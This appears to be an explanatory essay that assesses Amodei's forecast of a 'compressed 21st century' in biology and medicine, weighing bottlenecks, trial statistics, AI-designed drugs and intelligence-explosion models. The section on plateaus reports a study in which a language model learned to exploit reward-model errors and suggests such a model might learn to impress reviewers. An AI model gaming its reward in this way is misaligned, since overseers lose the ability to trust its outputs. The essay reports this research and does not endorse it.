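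Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to assumptions about weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth rises to 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers, but expects at least 30%, partly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

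### The case that society sets the pace

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a 2025 blog post, Cowen argues that the more productive AI becomes, the more the remaining human bottlenecks matter. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of approvals would become the constraint. As machines make goods cheaper, people also spend more of their income on services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly, so these services make up a larger share of the economy. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth.

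That forecast covers the whole economy, of which research is a small part. Biology could speed up severalfold without contradicting it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. On their website of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their thesis as a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. They argue that AI brings benefits when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

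This argument is stronger for the benefits of research than for research itself, since a biologist can make a discovery years before any hospital uses it. Amodei thinks medicine is unusual, because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist.

*Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, challenges the claim that AI will speed up research. The number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, which suggests that producing papers is not the bottleneck. They compare adding AI to widening a road when the delay is at a toll booth. AI could even slow progress by spreading errors. Their earlier review found more than 600 papers in which scientists had misused machine learning.

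They also worry that good predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who believed that the sun circles the earth could keep improving their forecasts by adding circles to the model, and AI would have helped them do it. This criticism applies most clearly to AI used to fit data. Amodei has in mind a system that would also invent the rival theory and design the observation to test it, but nobody has yet shown that AI can do this well outside mathematics.

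### The case that bottlenecks give way

The opposing argument is that weak links have historically been temporary. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had taken over no further tasks after that year. Most of that growth came from machines doing quickly what people had done slowly. Farmers, for example, once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

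Shortages also prompt people to work on removing them. Sequencing the first human genome cost billions of dollars, and biologists complained about the lack of data. Engineers then spent two decades making sequencing cheaper, and a genome now costs well under $1,000. A country of geniuses could work on hundreds of such bottlenecks at once.

One participant in an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious. The participant argues that AI could become far more capable than his definition requires, and could expand the supply of energy and computing power. The participant then asks how anyone could be confident that such systems wouldn't find ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he lists. Nobody can rule this out except where the limit is a physical law, and Amodei doesn't claim to. His forecast already assumes that AI will overcome some of these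 bottlenecks.

A forecast of five to ten years depends on how long it takes to find a way around each bottleneck, and parts of that work cannot be shortened. For example, someone may have to build a new instrument, test it and persuade other laboratories to trust it. Removing one bottleneck also exposes the next. AlphaFold reduced months of work on a protein's shape to a quick calculation, but Benjamin Jones observes that this did not speed up drug design as a whole very much. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* likewise predicts that new ideas will face barriers to implementation, even in a world with a country of geniuses.

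### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already writes code very well and each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compares what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that finish a line of code to agents that work unattended.

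| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If research had the same elasticity, AI could speed up progress tenfold only if it left no more than about 18% of the original spending unaffected.

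New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people have limited time to find and try new ones. Better AI could improve the apps, but it could not give people more time.

The study is limited because developers chose when to adopt the tools, the main data cover public code, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly. People also remained in charge of review, whereas powerful AI could do much of it. So the 30% figure applies to tools that speed up part of a job, and Demirer and colleagues accept that more capable systems could relieve some of the later bottlenecks.

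### Evidence from science

Studies of science find a similar gap between activity and progress, though science has no measure of progress as clear as a software release. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by about 5%. As Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, these are associations. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, and much of the AI in the data was far older and narrower than today's agents.

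*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that scientists who began using language models posted at least a third more papers, but that polished writing stopped being a sign of good work. Reviewers who judged papers partly by their writing can no longer do so, and they have more papers to read. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) reports that checking AI-generated papers has itself become a bottleneck, making publishing slower and more expensive.

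None of this shows that AI has slowed discovery, because the number of papers is a poor measure of either a speedup or a slowdown. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares the situation to the early decades of computing. Companies bought computers long before economists could find any effect on productivity, though the effect did eventually appear.

Claims are easier to check in mathematics, where a computer can do it, than in medicine, where somebody has to repeat the experiment to check a claim about how a drug affects the liver.

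## A century of biology and medicine in a decade

Amodei predicts that after powerful AI arrives, biology and medicine will make in 5 to 10 years the progress that people would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". These ranges allow speedups from 5 times (50 years of progress in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5). Pairing the low ends or the high ends gives 10 times, which is also his estimate of how much faster AI could make major discoveries.

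In October 2024 Amodei wrote that all his predictions might come true in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, which implies that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 and the predicted progress would be complete between 2031 and 2036. He compares that progress with what people would have achieved without AI. Nobody will be able to observe this baseline once AI is doing the research, so anyone checking the forecast will have to use the pace of past decades instead.

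He is very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one year because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and new microscopes. If a round of mouse experiments takes three months, a lab can run 20 consecutive rounds in five years but only four in one. A project that needs 15 rounds would fit into five years but not into one, however many mice and geniuses were available.

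### What Amodei expects

Amodei says his list of predictions follows no rigorous method and is almost certainly wrong in its details.

| Area | Prediction | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
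| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR cures most existing cases | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may take longest |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevention of most of it | Conditions that involve differences in brain structure may be harder |
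| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know within the 5 to 10 years |

He also expects better treatments for most other diseases, and much more control over weight, appearance and reproduction. The predictions for cancer and lifespan are based on past trends, so readers can check the arithmetic.

Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts people on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate after t years is 0.98^t of its starting value, so it would fall by 64% over 50 years, the low end of his range, and by 87% over a century. A 95% fall would take ln(0.05)/ln(0.98), or about 148 years. The trend therefore supports "most cancer" but not the 95% he calls possible, which would require progress about 15 times faster even if it took the full ten years.

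The 2% figure may also be too high. The American Cancer Society reports that the US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022, or about 1.3% a year. At that pace, it would fall by about three-quarters in a century. Part of that decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster research cannot repeat. The trend also covers only deaths, while Amodei predicts a 95% fall in new cases as well.

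His lifespan prediction extrapolates from the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75. But most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Saving a one-year-old can add 70 years to a life, whereas saving an 80-year-old usually adds only a few. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years between 1900 and 2000, but the number of years a 65-year-old could expect to live rose only from about 12 to 18.

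Curing the diseases of old age one by one would not double lifespans. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated in *In Search of Methuselah* (1990) that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei accepts that this is different from curing diseases, but he expects lifespans to keep rising on trend because smooth trends usually have many different causes. He also points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The same percentages would extend a 75-year human lifespan to between 94 and 113 years, a large gain but well short of 150.

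### From molecule to medicine

Amodei's predictions about disease depend on treatments reaching patients, which is currently slow. According to The Next Web (2026), a new drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs an average of $2.5 billion, including the cost of failures. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change. They then find or design a molecule that affects it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and begin trials in people.

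The table uses general figures for the first and last stages. For the stages in between, it uses typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Question | Usual length | Share that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Is there a molecule worth testing in people? | 3 to 4 years or more | Very few |
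| Phase I, 20 to 100 people | What dose is safe? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase II, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase III, 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30%, or 58% by another count |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 6 to 10 months | About 90% |

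The higher Phase III figure is from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which also reports that about 10% of drugs that enter trials eventually succeed. The FDA's figures imply an overall success rate of about 6%. Substituting Teslo's Phase III figure gives about 12%, which is nearer to 10%, so her Phase III figure is probably closer to current experience.

Companies also spend time between stages on planning, recruiting and waiting for permission. Amodei puts the typical time in the regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years. If a drug now takes 12 years and AI eliminated all the time before trials, it would still take 7 to 8 years, a speed-up of only about 1.6 times and another example of Amdahl's law. AI's actual savings so far are much smaller. The Next Web reports that it can shorten early discovery by 30% to 40%, or about a year out of 12.

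### Do good drugs pass trials quickly?

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

Statistics supports him on this. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and the drug improves the average result by d standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, the trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group. That is 1,600 patients per group if d is 0.1 but 64 if d is 0.5, so an effect five times as large needs a trial one twenty-fifth the size.

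Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators authorised in nine months and which he thinks they should have authorised in about two. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 44,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. By mid-November 2020, less than four months after the trial began, 170 of them had caught Covid, and 162 of those had received the placebo. He concludes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish. If many drugs are in trials at once and each needs only a few attempts, he thinks this would be fast enough to transform medicine in 5 to 10 years.

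But the vaccines had advantages besides working well. Covid was so common that the trial quickly collected enough cases. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed more than three years to collect as many from the same volunteers. Governments had also ordered doses in advance, and regulators reviewed the data as they came in.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, argues that Amodei confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. As a result, 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. But these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are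 infrequent and researchers must wait for enough to occur. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

This refutes the idea that a promising drug will automatically have a short trial, but it does not fully answer Amodei, who also expects much larger effects. Suppose a drug prevented every fracture. If 1% of untreated patients have a fracture each year, a one-year trial with 600 patients in each group would be expected to produce six fractures, all in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect, the chance of all six occurring in that group would be 1 in 64.

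Checking safety is harder to shorten. By a standard rule in statistics, if none of n patients has a side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n. A fatal reaction that affects one person in 200 could therefore go unseen in a trial that treats 600 patients, and ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Some harms also take years to appear. Under international guidelines, companies testing medicines for long-term use should follow at least 100 patients for a full year. Amodei's one-year estimate is therefore close to the minimum for such medicines unless the rules change.

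Long trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. For blood cancers, the FDA usually accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a change in the blood that predicts whether patients will live longer. If AI produced excellent drugs for every disease but trials stayed slow, companies would favour the diseases with quick results. Drugs against ageing, on which the 150-year lifespan depends, would probably come last.

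### Poor models of disease

Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, doubts that faster discovery will help much, even before trials begin. He coined the term "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* explains that the term describes how the drug industry has become less efficient since 1950 despite major gains in basic science and laboratory technology. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues estimated that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years.

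He blames much of this on laboratory models, such as diseased mice and cells in a dish, that do not predict what happens in patients. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell and colleagues measure the problem by the correlation ρ between a drug's score in a model and its usefulness in people.

Raising the correlation ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 can help as much as testing a million drugs instead of a thousand. Suppose that scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve, and researchers choose the highest-scoring drug. Its expected usefulness, in standard deviations above the average, is ρ multiplied by the expected highest score, which is about 3.24 for a thousand drugs and 4.86 for a million. If ρ is 0.4, the expected usefulness is 1.3 with a thousand drugs and 1.9 with a million. If ρ is 0.6, it is 1.9 with a thousand.

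In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argues that feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second. This is a strong objection to using AI only to generate more candidate drugs, but a weaker one against Amodei, who also complains about biological data and hopes AI will develop better animal and cell models, or even simulations. By Scannell's reasoning, such models would be extremely valuable. But researchers can confirm that a model predicts what happens in people only by comparing it with human results. Teslo describes this as a loop in which better AI requires better trial data, which requires more trials.

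K.Z. Szalay is more hopeful, arguing in an essay for the OECD that AI could make drugs fail less often in trials, though it will not eliminate the trials themselves. If the success rate rose from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if no trial became shorter.

People who develop and finance drugs disagree about how much of the remaining work AI can do. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory paperwork but not with running a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites. Powerful AI might do more than he expects, since it could negotiate with hospitals and monitor data through a computer, but it could not make patients enrol or fall ill sooner. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about the industry, says nobody knows how to clean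 up existing cellular data for AI, or whether it is possible. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, expects AI to transform the industry eventually, but only with more biological data and regulatory reform.

### More drugs, but not sooner

Testing many drugs at once makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, but it does not make the first success arrive much sooner. If each drug has an independent 10% chance of success, testing ten gives a 65% chance of at least one success, and testing 44 gives a 99% chance. But if AI takes a year to design a drug, and trials and approval take another seven and a half, patients must wait eight and a half years for the first one, no matter how many drugs companies test.

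On that schedule, no new drug would arrive within five years of powerful AI, and only one generation would arrive within ten. The next generation, designed using the lessons of the first trials, would arrive after 17 years. If trials took only one year, the first drugs would arrive after two years, and five generations would fit in a decade.

The late start would also create a rush. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so a century's worth is about 5,000. If none arrived in the first eight and a half years, the agency would have to approve them all in the last 18 months, or more than 3,000 a year. With 3,000 patients in each Phase III trial, the successful drugs alone would need 15 million volunteers. The number of drugs is a crude measure of progress, since one cure for Alzheimer's would be worth more than hundreds of minor improvements. Still, ten times the progress could briefly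 require far more than ten times the regulatory capacity.

Amodei's forecast covers "biology and medicine" together, but it could come true for biology and not for medicine. For example, biologists might discover in the fourth year what causes Alzheimer's but need another decade to show that a drug prevents it.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the agency should decide on it in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

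The best-known candidate is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. A 12-week Phase II trial in 71 patients measured how much air they could breathe out after a deep breath. IntuitionLabs reports that the measure rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. But the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and the two groups' margins of error overlapped. Insilico has since registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients. The company took only about 18 months to go from a target to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021, so the trials have already taken much longer than the discovery.

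Other results have been disappointing. Recursion's mid-stage trial of a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain found that the drug was safe but gave little evidence that it worked (Fortune, 2025). Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial.

AI-discovered drugs seem to do well in Phase I, with a reported success rate of 80% to 90%. That range comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted 21 successes in 24 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which includes the FDA's usual figure of 70%. In Phase II, where drugs must show signs of working, only four of ten succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. AI may be better at making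 safe molecules than at choosing targets that affect the disease.

Primack and Rychlewski report that *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender with Scannell among its authors, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They also mention a more encouraging case, in which Merck and Moderna use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour for a personalised mRNA treatment, given with an existing cancer drug. The companies announced that the combination met its Phase III goals for preventing cancer from returning or spreading. AI did one step in making this treatment, but that step helped produce a benefit in a large trial.

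All these drugs come from AI far weaker than the models of late 2026, and no drug those models designed could have finished its trials yet. The lack of approvals is therefore weak evidence about what powerful AI could design, but better evidence that faster discovery does not by itself speed up trials.

### Laboratories run by AI

AI has had quicker successes in the laboratory. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% fall in production cost. According to The Machine Herald (2026), the project ran 36,000 experiments over six months but used only one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

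In another project, GPT-5 improved a DNA-copying method over several rounds of experiments with the start-up Red Queen Bio. OpenAI reports that the method became 79 times as efficient and that GPT-5 introduced a new mechanism.

These projects support Amodei's claim that AI can direct experiments as well as analyse data. They were also unusually suitable for AI, because each had a single number to improve and quick results. Finding out why a drug fails in patients has neither advantage. The Ginkgo project took six months, which suggests that automation does not eliminate the delay between rounds, even when a laboratory can run thousands of experiments in parallel.

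### Proteins designed by GPT-6

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design proteins, a task that usually requires specialised AI, by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five targets tested in the laboratory.

GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The biotechnology company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19% that the specialised program RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, but the comparison is rough because the targets differed. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*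 (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another.

The models did better when they modified existing proteins. OpenAI redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to their target. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies already used as medicines, and 179 of 272 new versions (66%) still bound to their target. In a computer test of designing proteins around a fixed structural feature, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

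It is impressive that a general model can do this at all, and an 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can easily test a few hundred designs. But the work speeds up what was already the fastest part of drug development. Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine, and researchers must still find out whether the protein attaches to anything else, remains stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

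### MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make a similar-sounding claim about technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Amodei's argument starts from the history of biology, whereas theirs starts from the growth of research effort. They use the model

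growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace. This multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total rise of about 600-fold. They expect a much larger rise. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that is enough for over 300 years of progress.

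The model is weakest on physical experiments. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add laboratories and manual work, they give them a 30% share of research and assume that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of them, which in Benjamin Jones's model means an elasticity of substitution of 1. With Jones's typical estimate of 0.5, the same 30% share would limit the speed-up to about 11 times, however much thinking AI did, and the speed-up would be smaller still if ideas got harder to find.

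In a footnote, they also consider a model in which each extra researcher adds less, because experiments must be done one after another. Under this model, a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade but only about seven times as fast on average, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 100. They accept that their case is then no longer clear.

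Their conclusion gives Amodei little direct support, because they name drug development as a field where slow, expensive experiments would hold back progress. They argue that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They also allow for a delay of a few years between the growth in research effort and faster progress, whereas Amodei starts counting when powerful AI arrives.

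### Changing the rules for trials

Amodei has put more emphasis on regulation over time. In 2024 he thought trials were too slow, but expected highly effective drugs to often pass quickly under existing rules. In June 2026 he still expected a drug's effectiveness to help, but warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" the system.

He wants the FDA and its European counterpart to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. Computer models could predict how the body will absorb and respond to a drug, which doses to test and whether the drug is toxic, so companies would not need to test it on several animal species. Researchers could also build "synthetic" control groups from existing patient data, so trials would need fewer volunteers. He proposes more use of surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases, and new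 kinds of accelerated approval for treatments that unexpectedly work very well.

Teslo also favours surrogate endpoints, but her account of bone density suggests that qualifying them will be slow. Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She attributes the delay to data scattered among companies, poor funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process, not to scientific difficulty. AI could analyse such data quickly, but companies would first have to share them.

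Surrogates can also be dangerously misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. When researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths, they found two of the drugs increased them.

Teslo also proposes copying Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her informally that trials there begin about twice as fast as in the United States. The change would speed up the small, early trials from which researchers learn most about a disease, but it wouldn't shorten the long wait for results in Phase III.

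In his September 2026 essay, Amodei hopes that most major diseases will be cured within 5 to 10 years. Whether that is possible depends partly on how much time his reforms would save, which he does not estimate. If he was counting from that month and meant approved treatments, the deadline falls between September 2031 and September 2036. Treatments currently spend 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, so a cure approved by September 2031 would have had to enter it by September 2024, a month before he published his original forecast. To meet the 2036 date, researchers would have to find cures for most major diseases by September 2029 at the latest, or by September 2035 if reforms cut the pipeline to one year.

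## Whether the systems would stop near human genius

Amodei's definition sets a minimum level of ability, and his forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after some system reaches it. AI has never gone that long without improving. In December 2021, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but usually got long multiplication wrong. If systems improved as much after passing the laureate standard as they did in the five years to December 2026, AI well above that standard would do most of the work in the "compressed 21st century".

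### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in a book passage quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

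By definition, powerful AI is fast and runs as many copies. The definition sets only a minimum for intelligence, since a system must be smarter than a Nobel laureate but may be smarter by any amount. Even if intelligence never rose above that minimum, the number of copies would keep growing as the cost of running each one fell.

A group of minds cannot always match a single better one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet. Copies of one model would have even more trouble matching a better mind by voting, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bostrom nevertheless thinks the three kinds of superintelligence are equivalent in practice, since any of them could eventually build the other two.

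### Reasons to expect a plateau

Language models first learn by predicting what people wrote, and a perfect prediction of a mediocre chemist's paper would include the chemist's errors. A model can still surpass the people it imitates, within limits. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most likely move avoids many of them. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way. Picking the most likely move helps only when the players make different mistakes, and it cannot supply an idea that none of them had.

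To go further, a model needs feedback on its own attempts. Where no program can check an answer, developers usually train a second model to predict human ratings and reward the first for scoring well. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the limits of this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to predict its ratings, and then trained a language model to score well with the smaller models. The large model's ratings of the language model's answers rose at first, then fell as the language model learned to exploit the smaller models' errors. A model trained this way on research proposals might similarly learn to impress reviewers instead of choosing better problems.

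Computing power is another constraint. The computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold in a decade. If a training run costs $1 billion today and each dollar buys 40% more computing every year, then after ten years of fivefold growth a run would cost about $340 trillion, roughly three times the world's annual output. Growth in computing must therefore slow well within Amodei's window unless AI transforms the economy first. Once it slows, improvement would have to come mainly from better software, which may get harder to develop as researchers use up the easier ideas.

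### Reasons to expect them to pass it

Game-playing programs show that AI systems need not stop at human performance. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and played against itself. After each game, an algorithm strengthened the choices that had led to a win. Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days it beat that program by 100 games to none.

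Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. It improved faster at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day it was losing to the network that had learned only by playing itself, and it finished training as the weaker player.

Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won. Proof checkers and software tests provide similarly quick checks in mathematics and programming, but most of biology has none. This probably helps explain why AI's most impressive results of 2026 were mathematical proofs.

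The human maximum also reflects conditions that do not apply to a datacenter. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, runs on about 20 watts and has one lifetime to learn. Participants in the LessWrong discussion point out that people differ greatly in ability even within these limits, and infer that the point of diminishing returns is probably far above the most able people. The inference is reasonable but uncertain. There is no reason here to expect progress to stop exactly at the human maximum, but how far beyond it the useful gains extend remains unknown.

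The most likely outcome is uneven progress. Systems could go far past Nobel laureates on problems whose answers are quick to check, but take much longer to pass them where only people can judge the answers. AI research includes both kinds of problem, since a program can measure how fast a model trains but not whether a research direction is promising.

### When AI improves AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding objects that machines already help to build better machines. He argues that progress draws on the whole economy, so intelligence can explode only if the economy does, and recent growth gives little sign of that. This argument is good for chips, which need mines, factories and power stations,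 but weaker for software, which a company could improve using chips it already has.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this software loop. Suppose AI has taken over all software research and the number of chips is fixed. Let R be the total research effort so far, and A the amount of useful thinking that the chips can do with the best software available. A simple version of the model, in suitable units, is

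A = R^r.

Each doubling of research effort then produces r doublings of A. If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

The reason is a race between two effects. To double A, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes more work than the last. But the AI that does the work is also twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

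| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | About 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 times | 13 years |
| 1.0 | Equal | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 8 months |

A company could use a thousandfold rise in A to run a thousand times as many copies of a model at the same level, or fewer copies of a better model, so the rise would not necessarily produce a mind a thousand times as clever. And r could not stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to how much thinking a given chip can do.

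### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's estimates for particular kinds of software. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish was a little below 1, while most of the others, including the one for image recognition, were above 1. The margins of error were wide.

Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, draws r at random from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and lets r fall as software approaches its limits. Its overall guess is a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress is the gap between the models of late 2023 and those of late 2026. A jump of that size soon after powerful AI arrived would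 take the systems far beyond the laureate standard.

These percentages depend on r, which is very hard to measure. Suppose the efficiency of some software doubled eight times while the number of researchers doubled five times. Then r would be 1.6, which implies an explosion. But if research effort includes the computing used for experiments, it might have doubled ten times over the same period, and r would be 0.8, which implies a slowdown.

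*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing claims rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that the evidence for r above 1 is suggestive but highly uncertain. It recommends targeted experiments. One reader would rather study the obstacles to automating AI research at all, such as how much data models need and whether they can keep learning on the job. Those obstacles come first logically, because the formula applies only once AI does the research. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026.

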